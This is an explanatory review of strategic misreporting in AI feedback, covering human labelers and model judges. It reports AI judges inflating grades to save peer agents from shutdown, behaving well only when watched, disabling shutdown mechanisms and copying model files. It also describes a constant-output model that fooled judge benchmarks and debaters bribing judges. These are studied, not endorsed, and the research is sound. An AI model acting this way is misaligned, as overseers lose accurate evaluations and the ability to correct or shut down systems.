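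Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested how much welfare a strategyproof rule loses, using people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The rule follows a randomly chosen person, and in theory it can lose almost all the available welfare, because a majority with weak preferences can overrule a minority with strong ones. In all four datasets, it lost only a limited fraction. On kidneys and food donations, people mostly wanted the same things and differed in how much they wanted them. Some of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot dataset ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random, but this also happened under ordinary pooled training and under the rule that maximized total welfare.

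These results are a good reason not to treat 1/k as a forecast. They do not show how often people lie, because the researchers assumed the recorded choices were honest.

All of this work assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features. A feature can be any measurable property of an answer, including a combination of other properties, which makes the assumption less restrictive. But the guarantees cover only what the features capture. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe chatbot answers with 15 features and do not claim that 15 are enough. If training also changes how the model represents its answers internally, the guarantees become approximate.

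### Giving accurate labelers more influence

A developer can also reward honesty with influence. In the system that Hao and Duan (2024) propose in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, training runs in rounds, and each labeler states a probability that one answer is better than the other. The developer combines these into a weighted average, trains the model and puts it into use. Customers' experience then shows which answer was better, and the developer updates the labelers' influence:

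new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

Here α is a small number that controls how quickly weights fall. A labeler who believes that A has a 70% chance of being better has an expected squared error of 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.30 if they report 100%. On average, exaggerating therefore leaves the labeler with less influence than reporting their true belief.

With five labelers and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. A labeler with an average squared error of 0.1 in every round would finish with about 12 times the weight of one with an error of 0.3. Hao and Duan prove that the system's average error approaches that of the best single labeler as the number of rounds grows, which doesn't happen if the developer weights everyone equally. Their simulations match this result, but they used randomly generated opinions and correct answers, so they don't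 show how real labelers would behave.

Hao and Duan also conclude that taking the median encourages lying, the opposite of what Kleine Buening and colleagues found. The two groups disagree because they make different assumptions about what labelers want. Hao and Duan assume that labelers want the system to select their own report, so under a median rule labelers would all settle on a common number, whether or not they believed it. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that labelers care about how the finished model behaves, which seems closer to the motive of someone with a political aim.

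Accuracy weighting is weak against labelers who want to steer the model. They could build up influence by answering honestly on almost every question, then lie only on the few that matter to them. Suppose a labeler reports 100% while believing 30% on one of the 50 comparisons in a round. With α at 0.12, this lie would reduce their weight by about 0.1% on average. The system also needs a correct answer to compare reports with. Customers' experience can supply one for a question about whether code works, but it is much harder to establish one for how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

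*Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests a test that does not require waiting for customers. The developer shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. This should reduce the influence of people who click without reading. But a user trying to steer the model would still pass if they gave false preferences only on questions about their cause.

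### Malice and self-interest

Other researchers study how much damage false labels can do, regardless of why they are false. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) assumes that an attacker has corrupted some fraction ε of the data and looks for training methods whose performance declines gradually as ε grows. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends this to several AI systems trained together. According to the 2026 paper, the best possible guarantees in related problems allow an error proportional to ε.

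In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) treat false labels as rare outliers. Their method adds a correction term for each comparison and penalizes the total size of the corrections, so most stay at zero. A label that clashes badly with the rest gets a large correction and loses most of its effect. They prove that the method recovers the true rewards if the number of false labels grows more slowly than the dataset. In tests on robot control and text generation, it made training more robust to several kinds of corrupted labels.

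That condition fits scattered mistakes better than strategic labeling. If one labeler in ten always lies, the share of false labels stays at 10% however large the dataset becomes. The lies also push the model in the same direction, so they may look more like a minority opinion than like outliers.

Robust training limits the damage from a small fraction of bad labels, including those from an attacker who gains nothing. It helps little if most labelers exaggerate, which can happen when they all have the same incentive to do so. A strategyproof method removes that incentive for all of them, but only if they want what the theory assumes. The median gives some protection of both kinds, since a minority of labelers cannot push it beyond the range of the honest reports.

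Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of plausible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range shows that a hidden factor is dividing the labelers, which could be a difference in values or a campaign by a few of them. The method does not distinguish between these causes or remove the incentive to label strategically, but it could help a developer decide which answers to investigate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists the wider task of choosing payments, sampling and voting rules that hold up against strategic labelers as still unsolved.

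### What people do when they know they are training an AI

Labelers rarely know enough to carry out the cleverest lies. Exaggerating a feature that nobody cares about works only if the labeler knows which features the others ignore and which answers the developer is choosing between. Labelers usually see only their own comparisons, and the model may not appear for months. Simple steering, such as always voting for whichever answer is friendlier to a political party, takes none of this knowledge and nearly always pushes the model the way the labeler wants.

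The best evidence that people try to steer the model they are training comes from laboratory games. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or refuses, which leaves both with nothing. Some participants learned that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. In all five experiments, these participants changed their behavior to teach the AI to make fair offers, even when they would not benefit from the training themselves. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, with $1 to $6 at stake.

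This comes close to misreporting as defined here, because people changed their usual choices to influence what the AI would learn. Their aim was generous, but someone with a narrower aim could do the same. Treiman and colleagues also found that participants kept up the new behavior in a later session, after hearing that their choices would no longer train anything, so a developer can't assume that labelers will return to their ordinary judgments when they no longer have a reason to steer the model.

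The change may not involve much calculation. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) ran three more experiments on whether people deliberate when they train an AI. According to a summary of the paper by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, a fast, intuitive process explained the choices better than a slow, deliberate one. If so, labelers are more likely to favor answers that feel right for an AI to learn than to work out how a reward model will combine their reports with everyone else's.

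Accepting a few dollars is very different from comparing chatbot answers for a wage, and no public case appears to show a paid labeler deliberately steering a commercial model. Labelers may also behave differently in a large pool, where each has less power to steer the model. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's decisions mattered to an algorithm trained on many people's choices. When individual decisions mattered less, people chose more selfishly, and the algorithm learned to favor selfish choices. Labelers in a large pool may similarly feel less responsible for what the model learns.

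## Model judges whose verdicts depend on who is judged and what follows

Model judges now do much of the comparing that developers once paid labelers to do. Their verdicts can change with facts unrelated to an answer's quality, such as which model wrote it or what will happen to that model if the score is low. It is less obvious what a model judge could gain from a false report than what a human judge could, because the model has no wages, shares or political party.

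### What a model judge could gain

A judge's incentives can come from its training. If a developer rewards a judge whenever customers accept its verdicts, training will strengthen whatever habits please customers, and the judge may keep pleasing them after the rewards stop.

A judge's instructions can also give it a goal. If a company asks a model to grade its support chats and adds that the team needs good marks this quarter, the model has a reason to inflate the grades. These incentives are the easiest to find because anyone with access to the instructions can read them.

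A disposition that nobody intended is much harder to find. Language models learn from human writing, and developers then train them to be helpful and considerate. This process may make a model generally reluctant to cause harm, which affects its grading when a bad grade would hurt somebody.

A misreport is a verdict that differs from the judge's real opinion, but it is unclear what a model's real opinion is. A workable substitute is the verdict the model gives on the same answer when nothing depends on the result. If the verdict changes when something does, the answer can't be the cause. But language models also react to irrelevant wording, so a change alone doesn't establish a misreport, and the pattern of changes is more informative.

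| What the experimenter tells the judge | Judge with a fixed bias, such as a taste for long answers | Judge that softens when a prompt sounds serious | Judge that protects the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low score will get the model shut down | No change | Score rises | Score rises |
| A high score will get the model shut down | No change | Score rises | Score falls |
| Nobody will check the grades | No change | Little or no change | Protection increases |

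Reversing the consequences of a verdict is the most useful of these tests, because only a judge influenced by those consequences has a reason to reverse its verdict.

### Telling the judge what a low score will do

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether a sentence about consequences changes a judge's verdicts. They collected 1,520 answers before judging began and kept them fixed. The answers were to questions from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and to general questions from MT-Bench.

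A quarter of the answers were good, a quarter were refusals and a quarter were plainly harmful. The rest were borderline. One of these explained which household chemicals produce toxic vapor when mixed, without warning the reader to keep them apart.

Three model judges labeled every answer safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions. In the neutral version, the judge was told only that it was a helpful assistant. Each of the other three added one consequence: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. The judges made 18,240 judgments in total.

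The paper's headline result comes from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It labeled 33.1% of the borderline HarmBench answers unsafe under neutral instructions, but only 23.3% when high scores led to deployment, a difference of about 15 answers out of 150. All three judges became more lenient on these answers under all three framings, by 2.3 to 9.8 percentage points.

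The overall pattern is weaker. Gupta and colleagues report that verdicts became more lenient in 58 of 72 combinations of judge, framing, answer type and safety benchmark, but they count combinations with no change as lenient. Their appendix shows 46 that became more lenient, 10 that stayed the same and 16 that became stricter, so even their own rule gives 56, not 58. Most of the increase in leniency is on one benchmark.

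| Benchmark | More lenient | Unchanged | Stricter | Average change in unsafe verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 | −2.7 points |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 | −0.5 points |

One judge, DeepSeek-V3, accounts for 10 of the 16 lenient results on WildGuard. The other two judges became stricter on average when high scores led to deployment. The average change across both benchmarks is −1.6 points, while the paper gives averages between −2.2 and −3.5 for each judge and framing.

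The 72 results are also less independent than the paper's significance test assumes. Gupta and colleagues compared all three framings with the same neutral run, so if that run happened to be strict, every framing would look lenient. DeepSeek-R1 also ran with some randomness, so its verdicts would have varied a little even between runs with identical instructions.

Results were mixed on MT-Bench, which the 72 combinations leave out. Under the shutdown framing, DeepSeek-V3 labeled fewer borderline answers unsafe, but its unsafe verdicts on refusals rose from 55% to 66%. Refusing to answer an ordinary question is unhelpful rather than dangerous, so the judge was probably using "unsafe" to mean "bad".

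Leniency also reduced some errors. Under neutral instructions, the judge Qwen2.5-72B wrongly labeled 10% of the good HarmBench answers unsafe. Each of the three framings reduced this to 7.3%.

### Does the judge care about the consequences?

In Gupta and colleagues' tables, all three framings made judges more lenient on average. Unsafe verdicts fell by 2.2 points under the retraining framing, 1.3 under shutdown and 1.2 under deployment. The researchers had expected shutdown to produce more leniency than retraining, because shutdown is permanent, and deployment to make judges stricter, because a mistake would reach millions of people. They suggest that training has given the judges a habit of avoiding conflict, which any mention of high stakes can trigger.

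The deployment result is evidence that the judge does not weigh the risk to the public. The judge could still favor the model it is grading, because wide deployment is arguably good for that model. A high score helped the model in all three framings, so a judge that protects the model would have been lenient in all of them. Gupta and colleagues did not test a framing in which a high score hurts the model.

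They also did not control for the tone of the added text. Each framing began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and mentioned a safety program, an audit or a deployment decision, while the neutral instructions contained nothing similar. A control sentence about an important audit with no consequences would have shown how much of the change came from the tone.

The team then searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in 4,560 judgments for phrases suggesting that it had considered the consequences, such as "retrain", "shut down" and "my score", and found none. They conclude that developers can't detect this leniency by reading a judge's reasoning.

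That conclusion needs a better test. A keyword search would miss a paraphrase such as "this could end badly for the model". The search may also not have worked properly, because it found no matches in thousands of texts even though its list included "consequence" and "production", which are ordinary words in a discussion of dangerous chemicals. The records may be incomplete too, since under each framing the appendix lists only about ten DeepSeek-R1 verdicts, instead of 80, for each kind of MT-Bench answer it covers.

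All three judges were older open models, so the experiment provides little evidence about the leading models of late 2026. It provides reasonable evidence that a sentence about consequences can shift some borderline verdicts by a few points, but it doesn't establish that the judges were misreporting.

### Judges that protect another model

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) provides stronger evidence of misreporting. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did simulated office work that could lead to another AI system's shutdown. All eight sometimes acted to protect the other system.

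*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the grading tasks. In one, the judge marks 20 of another AI agent's outputs against a benchmark, and the company will retire the agent if its score falls below a threshold. The researchers chose outputs that deserve to fail. In another, the judge grades a year of the company's financial results from A to C. The company made losses throughout, so the correct grade under its guidelines is a C, which triggers the other agent's shutdown. The researchers count an inflated grade in either task as protecting the other agent.

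Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that "the peer preservation was not mentioned in the prompt at all." The judge learns about its relationship with the other agent from documents it reads during the task.

The researchers also varied whether the judge believed humans were watching. Fortune reports that some judges graded accurately when they thought they were being watched and altered the scores when they thought they were not. A judge with poor taste or a fixed bias would make the same mistakes in both cases. These judges could evidently grade correctly, but whether they did depended on the consequences, which is close to the definition of a misreport.

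In the monitored version, the judge learns both that it is being watched and that it faces retraining or replacement if it disobeys. The accurate grades could therefore come from the threat rather than from being watched, although in both cases the judge would be responding to an incentive.

It is less clear how often judges inflate grades. Potter and colleagues report rates of up to 99%, but their figures also cover disabling a shutdown system and copying a model's files to another server. Rates were higher for agents with a good record of cooperation (rated 9.5 out of 10 in the company files) than for those rated 2.1. That difference alone could be an ordinary halo effect, in which a good reputation makes mediocre work look better.

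The replication covered five of the models and found effects in the same direction in most scenarios. Its rates were within 10 percentage points of the originals for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but differed by more than 20 points for Gemini 3 Flash. The original team also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup. Google may have changed the model in the meantime, so any precise rate could soon be out of date.

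The replication team also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models they tested protected the human about as much as they protected the AI. Loyalty between AI systems is therefore not needed to explain the results. The original researchers had already suggested "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" as a possible explanation, according to a second article in Fortune (2026).

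If the cause is a learned disposition, it would help to know which part of training produces it. The replication tested OLMo-3-7B, a small open model whose developer publishes versions from several stages of training. The combined rate of protective behavior was 16.3% after the first testable stage, 17.5% after the next and 15.1% in the finished model. Attempts to copy the other model's files fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. Later training seems to have changed the form of the behavior more than the amount, although one small model is weak evidence.

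Written reasoning revealed more here than in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. When the model Kimi K2.5 protected another agent, its reasoning almost always mentioned a conflict with its instructions and included a justification. These tests seem to have involved copying files rather than grading, so the reasoning of a judge that inflates a score may reveal less.

Some models, especially the two Claude models, refused the task instead, sometimes saying that shutting down the other agent would be unethical. An open refusal is inconvenient but not a misreport, because the developer can see that there is no verdict and find another judge.

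The measurements are somewhat circular because a model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, extracted the scores from the transcripts in both the original study and the replication. The replication team checked 50 transcripts by hand.

### Preferring one's own work

A judge can also favor a model because they are the same model. This bias is hard to distinguish from poor judgment, because even the best models still produce flawed work. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own everyday tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the group's standard for employees.

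The tasks included designing charts and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a chart that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 made in an earlier round, which was too crowded to communicate well. A human designer given the same task made a clean and simple chart.

A model may prefer its own chart to a designer's because it can't tell when a chart is too crowded, not because the chart is its own. Such a model will draw crowded charts and also approve of crowded charts drawn by others. To show that a model favors its own work, a researcher has to compare how it rates its own poor work with how it rates equally poor work by someone else.

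*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. It defines self-preference as how much more likely the judge is to favor this answer than to favor a similarly inferior one from another model. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one 40% of the time, and another model's wrong answer to the correct one 35% of the time. Its self-preference is 5 percentage points, and the other 35 points reflect its difficulty with the questions.

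If a judge is the best model in the test, it should rank its own answers first, so a high self-ranking alone doesn't show bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own answers with "gold judgments", which stand in for the answers' true quality. Scores above the gold judgments suggest self-preference, although a judge that scores every model generously could also produce them.

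The ten judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) seemed to favor their own work in the raw scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its scores for itself and for others, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's work among the best. Generosity was also part of the explanation, since two judges gave inflated ratings and barely distinguished good work from bad. Once the researchers accounted for quality and excluded those two, the judges showed no sign of self-preference and were slightly harder on their own work for originality.

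A separate analysis that kept all ten judges also found no significant self-preference. But it found large differences between judges, so some may favor their own work while others do the reverse.

However, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that more capable models were no less prone to self-preference and in some cases more so. Developers therefore can't assume that the next generation of judges will be fairer.

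Most likely, some judges do favor their own work, but by less than a simple comparison of scores suggests. Even a small preference can matter in a close ranking. A judge that picks its own answer 55% of the time when two answers are equally good gives itself a 35-point lead on Arena's scale.

Self-preference is an ordinary bias unless the verdict depends on what the judge stands to gain. A judge would also have to recognize its own answer to favor it deliberately. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, an early study of the link between self-recognition and self-preference, found that GPT-4 was much better than two weaker models at recognizing its own summaries. But a judge could favor its own style without recognizing it.

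### Favoring similar models

Choosing a judge that isn't in the competition, as developers often do to avoid self-preference, may not be enough. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favored other models from their own family, including one that adjusted for answer quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both showed this preference when measured against expert human ratings. Another study found that judges favor models that behave like them, even those from other families.

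Familiarity is one possible cause of a judge's preference for its own model family. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text, and text from a similar model usually gets a high one. If the judge favors text it assigns a high probability, it will favor similar models without identifying them. *Who Judges Matters* tests this by recording the probability the judge assigns to each answer and checking how much of the family preference it explains.

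Judges from different companies may also share preferences that people don't. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behavior, then had people and three model judges rate what the models wrote. None of the model judges rated models from its own provider.

One trait, responsiveness, covered how well a model adapts to and engages with the user. On this trait, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same models. The judges may have been rewarding an idea of a good assistant that is common to language models. Contreras calls the result suggestive because it is based on only 25 models and is barely statistically significant. The correlation remained after he adjusted for length and formatting.

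If judges share the same preferences, adding more of them would make the verdicts more consistent but not more accurate. Peer prediction, which scores judges by comparing their reports, could have the same weakness. A developer needs some human ratings to find out whether the judges share preferences.

### What the judge is shown

Judges often see more than the question and the answer. If several AI agents discuss a question before one of them answers it, the judge may also see the discussion. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested how seeing the discussion affects the verdict.

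In the experiment, an agent answered a question in one to three sentences, read the views of six people with invented names, and then answered again. In some trials all six people gave the correct answer, in others all six gave the same wrong one, and in the rest they split evenly. For example, one question asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and the wrong answer was that you will develop arthritis. Six judges rated the agent's final answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the six views and once with them. Because the answer was the same both times, any consistent change in the ratings had to come from the judge.

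Seeing the discussion led some judges to give ratings that made the six people's effect on the agent look larger, and led others to give ratings that made it look smaller. A researcher could therefore reach a different conclusion just by switching judges. Averaging the ratings wouldn't solve this, because opposite shifts could cancel out and go unnoticed.

Some of the change may be reasonable. If a judge doesn't know what happens when people crack their knuckles, six people agreeing is some evidence. The judges often didn't know the correct answer. They rated only 73.3% of the answers that the team knew to be correct 4 or 5, compared with 97.5% when they could see the benchmark's correct answer.

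Guerra and colleagues recommend rating answers with and without the surrounding discussion, reporting each judge's results separately, and testing judges on answers of known quality. They compare the problem to clinical trials, where the doctor who assesses a patient often doesn't know which treatment the patient received.

The same precaution could help with self-preference and protective scoring, because a judge that doesn't know which model it is grading or what a low score will do has less information to act on. Gupta and colleagues also propose blind evaluation. But a model's style can give it away, and in Potter and colleagues' experiments the judge found out about the shutdown by reading files it needed for its work. The judge of an AI debate also has to see the discussion, because that is what it judges.

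### Honest judges that are fooled

An unbiased judge with no stake in the result can still give the wrong verdict if someone designs an answer to win its approval. In an extreme case from 2024, researchers built a "model" that ignored every question and always returned the same text, with no useful content. It achieved high win rates on popular benchmarks that used a model judge. The text imitated the structure of the grading instructions, which confused the judge about what to compare. The judge had no reason to prefer the empty answer, so this was manipulation by the contestant rather than misreporting by the judge.

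Developers have since adopted stronger judges, and that trick is easy to catch because anyone who reads a few of the answers will notice that they are all the same. A provider would do better with answers that look normal but contain something the judge scores too highly.

Newer judges still have such weaknesses. Guerra and colleagues cite experiments by Hwang and colleagues in which persuasive cues, such as a claim that most people agree, raised judges' scores for incorrect math solutions. They also cite work by Wang and colleagues showing that claims about popularity and authority can sway even models that reason before they answer.

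A model judge can be manipulated without anyone planning it. If a developer trains a model to score well with the judge, the training will reinforce anything that raises the score, including a confident tone or false claims of consensus. The developer may see only the rising score and take it for progress.

Giving the judge a correct answer to compare with is a good defense against persuasion, at least for questions that have one, but a much weaker defense against misreporting by the judge. In Potter and colleagues' experiments, the judges that raised another agent's score had a benchmark to grade against.

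## Judges in AI debate

Irving and colleagues designed debate for questions that have no answer key and that the judge could not answer alone. The judge must be able to make small checks correctly and must report the result sincerely. Researchers have since studied judges' ability at length, but they have mostly assumed their sincerity.

### What the argument for debate assumes

No judge has time to count the primes below a million by testing every number, but two debaters can narrow the question down. Alice states a total and a figure for each half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. If Alice's total was true, Bob has no winning reply at any stage, so her best strategy is to tell the truth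 from the start.

In theory, a judge who can make only quick checks could use debate to settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The theory assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is limited but makes no errors.

A false report from the judge is unusually damaging in such a debate because the whole answer depends on one check. If the last number is 7 and the judge says it isn't prime, Alice loses even though her total is correct. On an arena, honest votes would dilute a false one, but here the judge's vote is the only one.

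The design rewards only the debaters, so it gives the judge no incentive to reach a correct verdict.

Irving and colleagues worry about judges who make mistakes, since people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and teaching people to judge better. But teaching would do little about a judge who knows which side is right and wants the other side to win.

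*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe because it learned honesty from debates, with a human's verdicts as the reward. To save human time, Irving and colleagues would also train a model to predict the verdicts and let it judge most debates. If the human favored one side, that model would learn to favor it too.

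"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate with a judge that could have no stake in the outcome, a program trained to recognize handwritten digits from a few pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. With six random pixels, the program was right 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, it was right 88.9% of the time if the lying debater had to name a false digit at the start, and 74.4% if that debater could switch to a different one during the debate.

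### A judge who gains if one side wins

A small example, invented for illustration, shows what a stake does. A judge values a correct verdict at 1 and also gains b whenever side A wins. After the debate, the judge believes that B is right with probability p. Picking B is worth p to the judge, and picking A is worth (1 − p) + b. The judge therefore picks B only if

p > (1 + b)/2

With b = 0.2, the threshold for picking B is 60% instead of 50%. A judge who thinks B is 55% likely to be right will pick A, which is a misreport.

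The next table shows how much the stake reduces accuracy if the judge's final belief is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100% and is well calibrated, so that things the judge thinks 70% likely are true 70% of the time.

| Stake b | Belief in B needed to pick B | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 69% |
| 1 or more | B never wins | 50% |

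A small stake causes little loss because the judge lies only in close cases, where the other side was almost as likely to be right. The loss is b²/4, where b is the judge's stake, so doubling the stake quadruples the loss.

This calculation assumes the debaters' behavior is fixed, but debaters who know about the stake will adapt their arguments to it. A only has to keep the judge's belief in its answer at 40% or more, not show that the answer is probably right, so raising doubts about B may be enough. That would produce more close cases, which are the ones the judge gets wrong.

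Debaters can also change their answers to suit the judge. Suppose the judge of "Should we interview Eve?" is her friend and gains 0.2 from a "yes". Even if an honest debate would show that "no" is 55% likely to be right, the judge will still choose "yes". After enough of these verdicts, both debaters will learn to open with "yes", since Irving and colleagues allow them to give the same answer. The judge then has nothing left to decide, and the transcript looks like two AI systems independently reaching the same conclusion. Hiding which system is which wouldn't help, because the judge gains from a "yes" whichever system gives it.

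A judge may also acquire a stake in the outcome during the debate. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, point out that a debater might try to bribe or threaten the judge. This could work even if the debater couldn't carry out the promise or threat, as long as the judge believed it. The other debater could expose the offer, but that would matter little to a judge who wanted to accept it, unless somebody else was reading the transcript.

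### When the most persuasive answer is the true one

Kovařík and Carey mainly ask when debate leads a sincere judge to the truth. In their model, a long list of facts, called features, describes the world, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Two debaters each propose an answer, then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. The judge updates correctly on every revealed feature but ignores that a debater chose to reveal it. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

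If the answer depends on N features or fewer, the true answer wins, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With one more relevant feature, the true answer is no longer guaranteed to win. For some questions, the worst-case error is then the maximum possible. For others, the error averages one half, which is no better than always answering "50%" to a yes-or-no question.

Three kinds of question cause trouble, and each has an everyday equivalent:

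- **Are all ten doors in a building locked?** If each door is as likely to be open as locked, an honest debater who has shown nine locked doors has only brought the judge to even odds. The opponent just has to avoid mentioning the tenth. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair.
- **Is the number of lights switched on odd?** Knowing about every light except one tells the judge nothing. If lights are usually off, the judge will feel confident after each new fact and then reverse the verdict after the next one.
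- **Is a plan sound, if a critic can keep raising problems that have solutions?** A dishonest debater can make the honest one spend every turn on answering objections until the judge runs out of patience.

Kovařík and Carey suggest that a debate is probably far from finding the truth if changing who speaks last greatly changes the result. But a judge who always picks A would pass this test, because the order of speakers would never affect the result.

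Debate works better when each argument is an independent piece of evidence. Every argument then multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, and each debater does best by using their strongest ones. If the judge has a stake of 0.2 in A winning, the effect is the same as giving A one extra argument. B must reach odds of 60:40 instead of even odds, which takes evidence 1.5 times as strong. If the debate leaves no doubt that B is right, the judge still picks B, because a correct verdict is worth more than the stake. Once the stake reaches 1, no amount of evidence is enough to make the judge favor B.

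A judge with no stake who started out believing that A was favored 1.5 to 1 would give exactly the same verdicts. Kovařík and Carey briefly discuss judges with such mistaken starting beliefs but leave the analysis to future work. They model the judge as a setting of the game instead of a player, so their model can't describe a judge who chooses a verdict for its consequences.

### Committing to a rule in advance

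One way to limit a judge's discretion is to fix the rule for picking a winner before the debate starts. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies judges who do this, although its aim is to help an uninformed judge rather than restrain a biased one.

In the main example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage mostly raised or lowered productivity. Productivity moved one way in 32 of the 40 increases and the other way in eight, but the politician doesn't know whether it rose or fell in the 32. Two economists know every case, and each wants a different conclusion. The politician has time to check only four cases from each. Both economists can easily find four that support their side, so the politician can't tell from these cases which side has more.

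The politician can get around this with a rule unrelated to wages. Heckett and Conitzer give the example of favoring cases from countries with seven-letter names. The economist with 32 cases is more likely to have one that fits than the economist with eight.

A random ranking works the same way. Before the debate, the politician publishes a random ranking of everything either economist could submit, and whoever submits the higher-ranked item wins. If each economist names one case, the better-supported side has 32 of the 40 possible entries and wins 80% of the time. If each names a set of four, the better-supported side can choose among 35,960 sets and the other among only 70, so the better-supported side wins about 99.8% of the time.

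Naming sets of cases also helps when the evidence is more balanced. With 22 cases against 18, the better-supported side wins 55% of the time if each economist names one case, and about 71% if each names four. But the method only measures how many cases each side has. If the eight cases on one side are much better studies than the 32 on the other, the politician will still usually pick the side with 32.

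The ranking works even if neither economist knows what evidence the other has. If each knows the other's evidence, Heckett and Conitzer give a more accurate rule. The politician highlights about one set in 220 at random, separately for each economist, and a highlighted set beats an ordinary one. If both submit highlighted sets, coin flips made and published in advance decide the winner for each possible pair. The better-supported economist has about 160 highlighted sets to choose from and the other usually has none, so the right side wins at least 99.99% of the time.

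After the debate, the politician may want to abandon the rule. The winning economist may have submitted four obscure cases because they ranked highly, while the loser submitted four famous ones. That verdict may be hard for voters to accept and for the politician to defend. But if the economists expect the politician to abandon the rule, they will ignore the ranking and submit the cases that look most impressive. The politician will then have to compare two sets of four good cases, as before the rule.

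A stake in one side can also give the politician a reason to break the rule. Suppose each economist names one case, and the cases are ranked by random scores between 0 and 1. If B's case scores 0.99 and A's scores 0.98, B has only about a 56% chance of being the better-supported side. A sincere politician with no prior view would still follow the rule, because the side with the higher score is always more likely to be the better-supported one. A politician with a stake of 0.2 in A would want to break the rule. If A's case had scored 0.95, B's chance would be 73%, and even the politician with the stake would follow the rule.

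Because the ranking is public, anyone can see who should have won. This is an advantage over an ordinary debate, where a judge can always claim to have found one side more persuasive. But the politician could still manipulate the result in two ways. An economist loses immediately if a case turns out not to support their side, so the politician could falsely reject a good case, though a second person can recheck eight cases fairly quickly. The politician could also choose a ranking that favors cases one side is known to have, so somebody without a stake in the outcome should draw it.

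Heckett and Conitzer assume that the judge can enforce any rule. They also ask what happens when the judge can't, but there they consider multi-turn debates, in which the judge never sees how a debater would have replied to a different argument. They don't analyze a judge who has an incentive to break the rule.

### Experiments with human and model judges

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two studies from 2022 in which short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and that debaters selected for persuasiveness helped even more. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the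 debaters had no such hidden information.

More recent studies have examined judges' prior beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while hearing from a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3 points. After debates, the human judges were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for model judges that played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

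*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 507 people and several models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely lost interest in developing them. Judges answered before and after each debate.

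| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
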